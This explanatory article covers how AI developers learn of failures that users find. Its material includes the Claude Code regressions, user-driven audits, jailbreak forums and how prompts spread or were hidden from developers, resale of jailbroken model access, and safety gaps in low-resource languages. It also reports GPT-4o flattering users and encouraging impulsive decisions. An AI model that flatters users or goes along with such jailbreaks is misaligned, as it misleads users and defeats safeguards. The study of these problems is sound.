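# How AI developers learn of model failures that user communities already know about

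## From a user's discovery to a developer's fix

An AI developer, the company or laboratory that trains a model and offers it to users, tests the model before releasing it. Staff run evaluations (fixed tests that produce a score) and do red teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail). After release, many more people use the model than tested it, and some of them find failures that the developer has not seen. Doctors, speakers of less common languages, disabled users and members of forums devoted to breaking safeguards can know of a failure before the developer does. For the developer to fix it, news of it has to reach someone at the company who can recognise the problem and act on it.

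For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had got worse. Some found it less intelligent, others found it forgetful and repetitive, and some saw their usage allowance run down faster than before. Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it could not at first tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its employees' use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problem.

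Anthropic eventually confirmed that Claude Code had become worse, as users had said. It found three separate changes responsible and undid the last of them on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that people described very different symptoms because each change affected different users at different times. One change contained a bug that appeared only when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. From then on, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. Many employees were using a test version of the product, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from them. Anthropic said that users who sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples online had made it possible to find the problems.

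### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form, defines four overlapping terms for failures like these. Suppose a model that summarises prescriptions sometimes reads the symbol for micrograms as milligrams, a thousandfold error.

- The misreading is a flaw: a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Nobody needs to have come to harm.
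- A clinic connects the model to the software that prints patients' dosing instructions, and nobody checks the printouts. There is now a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.
- Someone who wants more of a controlled drug than the doctor prescribed learns of the misreading and could trigger it on purpose. To a security professional the flaw is a vulnerability.
- A patient takes the printed dose and ends up in hospital. That is an incident, a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy.

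Hazard and vulnerability have almost identical formal definitions, but safety engineers use the first word and security professionals use the second, usually with an attacker in mind. As a result, a programme that accepts only vulnerabilities would accept a report about the drug-seeker but reject one about the clinic, even though the same misreading causes both problems. A register that accepts only incidents would have nothing to record until the patient became ill.

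### What can stop a report

First, someone notices a model failure, other people reproduce it, and someone reports it to the developer. The developer then triages the report, sorting it by validity, severity and responsible team. If all goes well, the developer acknowledges the flaw and fixes it, and the finding becomes public.

Users need some knowledge of a subject to notice a model's errors in it. A pharmacist would spot a thousandfold error in a dose, but a patient reading the same printout might not. Even a visible flaw can attract little comment. Portrait AI, a phone app from 2020, repainted photographs in the style of eighteenth-century European portraits and turned people of colour into white people. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the app's users kept posting their portraits without much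 mention of this.

Reproducing a failure is harder with a language model than with most software because the same question can get a different answer on the next try. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that people reporting bad outputs state how often those outputs appear for relevant prompts, which a single screenshot cannot show.

In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on outside testing, Longpre (2025) said that people who find a flaw tend to keep quiet because they don't know where or how to report it, email one company, or post it on social media before anyone else can. An email to one company doesn't alert other developers whose models have the same flaw, and flaws often carry over between similar systems. A public post reaches all of them, but also anyone who wants to exploit the flaw. Terms of service can also discourage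 testing, since some prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who do such research in good faith.

Triage can fail because a report lacks small details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact version of a model and how the person accessed it, for instance through the developer's website or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. A report may also describe a type of flaw that the programme doesn't accept, or look like ordinary grumbling, as the early Claude Code complaints did.

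Users can be right that a product has got worse but wrong about the cause, and disagreement about the cause can hinder acknowledgment of the problem. After one user published a detailed analysis of Claude Code's decline, a member of the product team who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny thanked the user for the careful work but disputed part of the explanation. He wrote that a suspected setting only hid the model's reasoning from the screen and did not change the reasoning itself. Anthropic later gave three causes for the decline, and that setting was not among them.

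Acknowledging a failure doesn't guarantee a fix either. Portrait AI's developer apologised to people of colour in the app's description and promised to fix the problem soon, but users were still posting examples twenty months after the first complaints. Sometimes the fix for one complaint causes another. Anthropic made one of its three changes, lowering the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, because users had complained that long reasoning made the program seem to freeze.

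Ideally, the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. If a flaw affects several developers, the finding may come out when only some of them have fixed it. Users who investigate a system together on social media usually work in public from the start.

### How users turn a suspicion into knowledge

Researchers call such investigations user-driven audits. One of the best documented began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague on Twitter. He noticed that the site's automatic cropping always seemed to favour his face, even when he changed the order of the images.

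Other users wanted comparable cases, and many adopted the same test. They made a single image with Barack Obama's face at one end, Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other and a wide blank space between, so that the algorithm had to select one. It appeared to favour McConnell however they arranged the faces. Some people proposed other explanations, such as contrast, a smile or a pair of glasses. One suggested darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's to see whether the result changed, and another wrote a program to post test images systematically. Twitter acknowledged on October 1 that the algorithm could cause harm, and removed it in May 2021.

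The participants roughly follow the steps of any empirical inquiry: they notice something odd, compare cases, form a hypothesis and test it. Unusually, the work is divided among many people who each do very little. Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets from this audit and three others, labelled 1,800 by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. In the cropping case, only about 15% of tweets offered a hypothesis or evidence. About 69% were "escalation", mostly emotional reactions to what others had found, and about 94% of participants posted just once.

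Li and colleagues think the reactions were useful because they drew in journalists and pushed companies to respond. Four cases, all picked partly for their visibility, are not enough to establish this, but the Portrait AI case is consistent with it. Almost three quarters of the tweets about that case contained evidence, though many came from people who were just sharing their portraits. The case got little press coverage, and no fix followed.

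In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) found that people's own encounters with social bias strongly guided where they looked for harmful search results and how they interpreted them. The researchers asked 23 people to search Google Images for harmful results while thinking aloud, and then to keep a 14-day diary of anything similar they met online. The participants submitted 160 reports, 74 of which came from everyday use rather than deliberate searching. They also noticed problems the researchers had not anticipated. The researchers had included a search for wedding pictures because the results lacked same-sex couples, and many participants pointed out that disabled people were missing too. Small groups later discussed the reports in workshops, which DeVos and colleagues judged invaluable.

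Such reports are noisy, and only 84 of the 160 included any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was involved. A large audit can also end in dispute. In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that Apple's credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, and many others told similar stories. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination against women. It blamed poor management of the product's release. Some critics rejected the regulator's methods, and users kept reporting disparities.

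### Why in-house testing is not enough

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for outside testing. This position paper has 34 authors from machine learning, software security, law, social science and policy. It starts from the range of things that can go wrong. In his talk, Longpre estimated that about a billion people were using these systems in tens of languages, and he doubted that the internal teams had a fluent speaker of each. People use the same models for companionship, programming and medical questions, and it may take a doctor or lawyer to see that an answer is wrong.

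Longpre and Appel divide testers by their independence. First-party testers work for the developer, second-party testers work under contract to it, and third-party testers have no contract with it. Third-party testers are numerous, have varied expertise, and have the least reason to protect the developer. To make use of them, Longpre, Klyman and their co-authors propose standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected company.

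How much goes unreported today is uncertain. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, but they give no count. The paper's authors include people from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose business is running reporting platforms, and from Google and Microsoft, which would receive the reports.

Developers' own accounts of their mistakes are stronger evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before launch. The evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, so they had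 no score to set against the good results. OpenAI went ahead, which was partly a failure of judgment given the testers' concerns. It began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout. The company also said that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so any testing team is a tiny and often unrepresentative sample of the users. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argue in *End-User Audits* that experts can only test the hypotheses that occur to them. They built a tool that let people without technical training audit Perspective API, a widely used system that rates how toxic a text is. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, these users found the problems that experts already knew about and some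 that nobody had flagged.

Developers who try to involve users in finding failures run into difficulties. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had involved users in audits, in part to find problems their own teams missed. The practitioners struggled to recruit users with the relevant background. If they gave users too much guidance, the users might look only where the team had already looked. Combining users' answers was also difficult, because a majority vote can hide a harm that affects a minority. Concerns elsewhere in the company about bad publicity, privacy and legal exposure were further obstacles.

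Personalisation widens the gap. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, points out that most audits test a model with no memory of earlier conversations, while many products now adapt to each user over time. A harm that builds up over weeks of use will not appear in a test that starts afresh with every question. Cha presents an argument rather than an experiment, but the Claude Code bug is a small example of this problem, since it appeared only in sessions with a history. A product might instead learn from repeated conversations what each user finds harmful. Cha warns that users from minority groups could then have to do more work and give up more privacy than others, and argues for audits that continually involve users and communities.

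In-house teams remain better at several things, and Longpre calls them phenomenal and wants outsiders to work alongside them. In-house teams have deeper access to the system, which matters most for finding the cause of a failure. To explain part of Claude Code's decline, Anthropic removed lines one at a time from the standing instructions it gives the model and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Users had noticed a problem, but they could not have run that comparison on the company's own tests. In-house teams can also act before anyone outside has the model. OpenAI checks its most advanced models before release for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whereas users could report such an ability only after the model was public.

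## Forums where users share jailbreaks

Some users deliberately try to make models fail by using jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. People began sharing jailbreaks online soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They share them on public forums such as Reddit, in invitation-only groups on the chat platform Discord, and on websites that collect prompts, the texts that users type into a model. Universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, are the most valuable because thousands of people can reuse one that a single person wrote.

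### Who takes part and what they want

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried to get something the chatbot at first refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. The survey counted any such attempt, so many of these people may never have visited a jailbreak forum.

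*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, lists curiosity, fun and concern as motives. Some participants treated it as a game, some were looking for risks, and others wanted material to post. Attention was also a motive, and one participant recalled that 100,000 people saw a tweet in which ChatGPT rewrote the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the Canterbury Tales. According to PsyPost's account of the interviews, many participants saw their work as a public good because it could help developers find vulnerabilities before malicious people did.

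Newcomers can do well at jailbreaking. The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny, whom VentureBeat called the most prolific, had started only about nine months before the interview and had never jailbroken anything before that. Fortune (2023) found anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors in the community.

Many people just want a model with fewer limits. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted 2,674 prompts that a public collection had labelled as jailbreaks. They set aside 1,036 of them, all from one website, because each served a single purpose, typically getting explicit content.

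Other users jailbreak models for money. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, a researcher at Open Measures, a threat-intelligence service, said that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into an ecosystem with a division of labour, spread mainly across 4chan, Discord and Telegram. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) reports that security researchers found Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals, reselling jailbroken access to the chatbot Grok. Kriminal.ai has a public price list, and anyone can find it through Google. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a commercial hacking tool that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built on jailbroken Claude models.

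### How members find out what works

Forum members have no official test of a jailbreak, so they rely on each other's attempts. Jailbreak Chat, a website that a jailbreaker named Albert founded in early 2023, let visitors add prompts, try other people's and vote them up or down based on how well they worked. Users could change their votes, so a prompt that stopped working could drop down the list. On other sites, comments serve a similar purpose. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Anything Now* that discussion of a newly shared jailbreak was often about whether it worked.

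"Do Anything Now" (Shen et al.) remains the most detailed record of the early forums. It covers December 2022 to December 2023 and draws on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including 1,405 that users had labelled as jailbreaks. Three people checked a random sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

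They also tested whether the prompts worked. They had GPT-4 generate 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and reviewed the questions by hand. They asked each question five times with each of 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar jailbreaks. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, 37 of the 55 prompts got an answer more than 80% of the time. So did 50 of 129 prompts from smaller groups.

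Jailbreaks that many people had copied and adapted were more likely to work than less popular ones (67% against 39%), which suggests that forum users were reasonably good at picking out effective prompts. But they overlooked some, since sixteen of the less popular prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The jailbreaks account for only part of these success rates, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without one. For example, it usually gave legal opinions or helped with political lobbying when asked. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the average jailbreak raised the share of questions answered from 5% to 52%.

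### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

The 1,405 jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only once, much like the participants in the Twitter cropping audit. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 in three Discord groups over 250 days and moved quickly to newer models as they came out.

Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts into families so that they could follow the spread of an idea even when its wording changed. They measured how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters of linked prompts. This produced 131 families. About 91% had fewer than nine prompts, and these typically appeared in two sources over 42 days. The 11 larger families reached seven sources on average and lasted 208 days.

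A typical family of jailbreaks started on Reddit or Discord and appeared on prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large family appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants began to appear on other forums and Discord about a month later. But from September 2023, more than 75% of newly shared jailbreaks came from prompt-sharing websites, and some families appeared there first.

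Some members tried to prevent this spread. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites. The researchers found Discord users explicitly asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A jailbreak is useful only until the developer blocks it, so anyone who wants to keep using one, or to sell access, has a reason to keep it quiet. People who want recognition or a fix benefit from publicity. Bug bounties with confidentiality terms can give people another reason to stay silent.

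Five of the tested prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. That figure measures how long the prompt stayed on the web, which may be longer than OpenAI was unaware of it, because posts remain online after a developer has read them and even after it has fixed the flaw. A developer can also know about a jailbreak for some time without having a remedy. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. The figure can also understate how long a developer was unaware, since a prompt may circulate privately before anyone posts it where researchers can see it.

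Tests of the same jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 provide the best clue to what OpenAI knew. Prompts from the large families succeeded 69% of the time on the March version and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the November version. The November version refused even to add one and one when the request included one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. If so, OpenAI knew about this kind of prompt by November at the latest. The June result doesn't show whether OpenAI was still unaware of the prompts or knew about them but had not yet found a good defence.

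### How fast the forums' findings change

*JailbreaksOverTime* looks at how quickly the jailbreaks in use change. Piet and colleagues could not obtain a developer's records of real use, so they simulated it from 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat. They assumed that half of users choose a jailbreak in proportion to its total votes, as a beginner might, and the other half in proportion to how fast it is gaining votes. They added prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites, and ordinary questions that people had asked a chatbot.

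They then trained a jailbreak detector on only the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so new jailbreaks resembled old ones closely enough for an outdated detector to catch most of them. When the researchers retrained the detector every week on its own classifications, it missed about 0.3%.

The data all come from 2023, and the simulation may understate the pace of change. Shen and colleagues noted that Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May that year, so later votes may reflect an ageing list. The study also left out computer-generated jailbreaks and those that need several turns of conversation. The researchers expected completely new methods to appear eventually and a detector retrained on its own judgments to miss them.

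In *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues used software to search online communities between January and May 2025. They found 198 distinct jailbreaks and similar attacks, 43% of them on Discord, 31% on Reddit, 18% on the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% on security forums.

These shares depend heavily on where the software looked. The paper names three general AI forums on Reddit, but not the main jailbreak forum. The software also monitored X, where Pliny and other jailbreakers post, but none of the 198 came from there. The study is a snapshot and does not measure how findings move from one platform to another. Its diagram of a jailbreak spreading between platforms is hypothetical. The paper says that communities often find vulnerabilities weeks or months before formal assessments do, which is plausible, but its data cannot confirm this.

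### Bans and closures

The main Reddit forum for jailbreaks, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on December 18, 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that members got no warning. In its notice, Reddit cited only Rule 8, which usually covers interference with normal use of the site.

Around the same time, Pliny noticed that X's new terms of service, due to take effect in January 2026, would forbid jailbreaking. Users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. GitHub was also removing collections of jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb thought the platforms seemed to be coordinating, but its evidence was mainly the timing.

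Users kept sharing jailbreaks after the ban. Many members moved to Discord, and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can take them down. Anyone could read the Reddit forum without joining, but a developer or researcher has to find a Discord group and get an invitation. A ban can therefore hide jailbreaks from the people who would fix them, although it also makes them harder for casual users to find.

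### How developers can learn from the forums

Developers can learn of these jailbreaks most simply by having staff read the forums. A member of the Claude Code team answered complaints on Hacker News, and safety staff can follow jailbreak forums in the same way. They can use the comments to judge whether a prompt works and which version of a model it affects. But they can read only the forums they have access to, in languages they understand.

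Developers also have to check the public posts they read, because some may be wrong. After Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it was at least able to look at the evidence and give a specific answer.

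Automated collection covers more posts than a human reader can. The *PrompTrend* software checked its sources every hour, searched for 127 terms and used a language model to judge whether each matching post was relevant. Like a human reader, it missed private groups and posts in languages other than English. The number of posts is also a problem. Gasmi and colleagues write that the software cut about 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates, and that 2,800 vulnerabilities qualified for detailed assessment. They do not explain the difference between that figure and the 198 vulnerabilities they tested.

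Forum labels can also mislead an automated system. Only about a third of the 2,674 prompts that Piet and colleagues sorted were universal jailbreaks. A developer that counted every post tagged "jailbreak" would overestimate how many general weaknesses its model had, and would still have to work out which posts mattered.

Developers also hold competitions to attract jailbreakers. In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, and opened a red-teaming challenge with $500,000 in prizes. Before the release, the models had done about as well as its earlier o4-mini on OpenAI's standard jailbreak tests. Despite the prize money, Pliny announced a jailbreak on X almost immediately, according to Dataconomy (2025).

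In a competition, the developer can specify the evidence it needs and knows which model the entrants are testing. The competition can start before the model is released, as when Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system. But the organiser chooses the subject and the dates. Anthropic's programme focused mainly on jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so someone who found a different kind of failure would have had to report it elsewhere. People who want to keep using a jailbreak, or who make money from it, have little reason to enter.

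### Does open posting speed up fixes or help criminals?

A public post reaches every developer at once and attracts variants of the jailbreak, which developers can use to build a broader defence. The 2023 tests give this argument some support. Prompts from the large, widely shared families succeeded 10% of the time on the November version of GPT-3.5, compared with 16% for prompts from the small families. The best prompt from a large family succeeded 48% of the time, and the best from a small family 87%. Three of the small-family prompts still worked more than 80% of the time, and two of them came from Discord.

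The jailbreaks that had received the most attention had therefore declined the most in effectiveness. Publicity may not be the only reason, since a family of many near-identical jailbreaks could be easier to detect. The fix was also slow. The earliest large family had been public since January, yet the June version of the model was almost as vulnerable as the March one.

During those months anyone could copy a working prompt. Shen and colleagues noticed that websites had begun to offer models bundled with jailbreaks as a ready-made service, so users no longer needed to understand how the jailbreaks worked. Posting jailbreaks openly is harder to defend when people can download the model, as with gpt-oss, because the developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded.

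It is less clear how much serious crime depends on public posts. Services such as Kriminal.ai show there is a market for jailbroken access, but their owners would lose business if a developer blocked their method, so they have good reason to keep it private. Gasmi and colleagues placed none of their 198 findings in their highest risk category and suspect that the most dangerous ones stay in criminal forums. If they are right, closing public forums would mostly affect hobbyists and people with limited skill, which could prevent some harm but would do little to stop professional criminals.

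Coordinated disclosure is usually the best compromise for a model that the developer runs itself, but it works only if the details reach the developer. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the administration. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company understood that the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak, but the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

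## Speakers of languages other than English

Hausa speakers can come across a model failure without looking for one, just by asking about a household product. More than 100 million people speak Hausa, mostly in West Africa. Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, asked one of OpenAI's downloadable models in Hausa about the health benefits of fiya-fiya, an insecticide, and shinkafar bera, a rat poison. The model recommended eating both. Of the 61 people he surveyed, 98% knew that the products were toxic, and the rest had not heard of them.

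These questions were leading because they assumed there were benefits, but Inuwa-Dutse points out that the model could have answered that it didn't know. In the examples he published, it mistook the insecticide for the leaves of a tree and the poison for a kind of locust. A tester who spoke only English would probably not have thought to ask these questions or noticed the errors in the answers.

Hausa is a low-resource language, meaning that little digital text is available for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Inuwa-Dutse attributes the errors mainly to too little safety training in such languages. His examples also fit a simpler explanation, that the model had not learned the words. The two problems need different fixes, but tests in languages other than English often don't distinguish between them.

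### Why safety training in English may not carry over

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests with suitable replies, and by rewarding the replies that human raters or other models prefer. Most of this material is in English. For the training to work in Somali, the model has to recognise a harmful request in Somali, and it may have seen too little of the language to do so. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and names uneven training text and a shortage of ratings from native speakers among the main causes of such failures. It also cites evidence that teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing safeguards even when the new text is harmless, which is a concern for anyone adapting a model to an African language.

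Developers may not notice these weaknesses because many tests in other languages are translated from English and can stop measuring what the originals measured. In the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a project of several governments' AI institutes, one question about T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" was meant to test whether models would help with copyright infringement. The Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese responses pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would not have been infringement there.

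A translated test also leaves out harms that exist only in another culture. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", an insult in South-East Asia for people of Asian descent who have adopted Western values. Someone writing an English test of hate speech would probably not include it. Translation can also make harmless text look offensive. One Chinese word that translates as an obscenity can be praise for a person's talent, so a filter that relies on translation might block a compliment.

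Most large tests use an automated grader, usually another language model, to judge the responses, and graders make more mistakes in some languages than in others. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with human reviewers in English and Korean. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 on English prompts and 0.65 on Korean translations. Most other graders also did worse in Korean, including some from Korean companies.

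Some simpler graders search for set phrases such as "I cannot", so they can also miss refusals that are worded politely. The reviewers in the joint exercise found that models tended to avoid direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt "no" would seem rude.

### How to calculate a refusal rate for each language

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, measured it for four small models that people can run on their own computers. He gave each model 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali, having checked the translations himself as a native speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the responses into three groups, and Dahir labelled the few that it declined to judge. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, produced these results:

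| Response | English | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 100 | 7 |
| Gave harmful help | 0 | 12 |
| Unclear | 0 | 81 |

The model refused in all 100 of its English responses and in 7 of its 100 Somali responses, a gap of 93 percentage points. That gap overstates the difference in harmful help, which the model gave in 12 Somali responses and no English ones, a gap of 12 points. The other 81 Somali responses were incoherent, off the subject or in the wrong language. Without them, the Somali refusal rate is 7 out of 19, or about 37%, and the gap in refusals is 63 points.

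Dahir also asked 50 harmless questions in Somali, and Llama gave a helpful answer to only 2% of them. Its Somali was too poor to be much help with harmless or harmful requests. This protection against misuse may disappear as models learn the language. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, was the best of the four at Somali, and it produced all nine harmful responses that Dahir judged to be coherent passages.

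Testers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a garbled response as a refusal. According to *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B looked very safe in Hausa by refusal rate alone, but nearly all its refusals were of poor quality. Dahir counted garbled responses separately, and in his test the same model refused only 25% of the Somali requests.

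### Whether the gap still exists

Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4's safeguards failed 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones.

To see whether newer models still gave more unsafe responses in low-resource languages, Lee and colleagues repeated MultiJail, a test from 2023, on 13 models, most of them from 2025 or 2026. They collected 81,900 responses in ten languages and compared the share of unsafe responses in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with the share in four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

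For GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of unsafe responses differed by half a percentage point or less between low-resource and high-resource languages. Lee and colleagues write that the gap was within one point for all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their figures show that Gemini 3 Pro did 2.8 points worse in the low-resource languages. Mistral Large 3 did 8.8 points worse and Llama 3.1 8B 17.4 points worse. A small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. Across all 13 models, 24.5% of responses were unsafe in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones.

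Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AFRIGUARD*, with prompts in ten African languages and English. They used an AI model to write scenarios for each country and had three native speakers check whether the scenarios were realistic. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the responses out of 100 for safety and for language quality. The table shows five of the ten models they scored this way.

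| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Large closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, have small gaps in both the MultiJail rerun and AfriGuard. Llama 3.1 8B does badly in every test that includes it. Google's Gemini models fall in between, with a gap of 2.8 points in the rerun and about 5 in AfriGuard. Faruna tested only an older and cheaper Gemini model, so his result is weak evidence about GPT or Claude.

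The MultiJail rerun also included none of Faruna's four languages. Gemma 2 9B had almost no gap between languages in the rerun, but in Dahir's test it refused 100% of requests in English and 60% in Somali. A model can evidently do well in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and still have trouble with a language that has less text online.

Faruna's prompts make his gap hard to interpret. His English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages were framed culturally, for example as requests for folklore or a historical drama. He argues that language matters more than framing, but he doesn't report a full comparison in which only the language changes. He also used only 14 prompts per language, so one response changes the rate by seven points.

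Lee and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the prompts can matter. They had refined elaborate jailbreaks in English against American models, and 12 of 14 models gave less harmful responses when the same prompts were in Korean. When they cut the prompts down to plain requests, five open models, which anyone can download, complied more often in Korean than in English, by 6 points on average, while five closed models complied less often, by 4.5 points. The elaborate jailbreaks were probably less effective after translation. Some models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, up to about twice as many as in English, and Korean speakers may notice these refusals more than compliance with harmful requests.

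Faruna's grader probably exaggerated the gap as well. It looked for English phrases such as "can't help", so it could count a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna acknowledges this. He also describes one harmful response in each language, so the problem is at least partly real. AfriGuard's grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a different weakness because it comes from the same developer as the top-scoring model. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of its judgments.

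The studies suggest that the gap is now only a few points for the best closed models, at least in languages with a fair amount of text. It is still large for small open models, which matter in poorer countries because they are cheap to run. The only evidence for Igala is Faruna's 14 prompts. Even the best model in AfriGuard wrote noticeably worse in African languages than in English, so people who use it in those languages may get safe but less useful answers.

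### A joint test with human reviewers

The joint testing exercise relied less on automated graders. Singapore led it, and institutes and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also took part. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. An automated grader judged whether each response was safe and relevant. People who knew the language then reviewed the responses, and their verdict overrode the grader's when the two differed.

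Safeguards in other languages lagged slightly behind those in English. On average, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The languages that lagged included Mandarin Chinese and Japanese as well as languages with less text, such as Kiswahili. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. At least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On questions about private information, however, both models did better in some other languages than in English.

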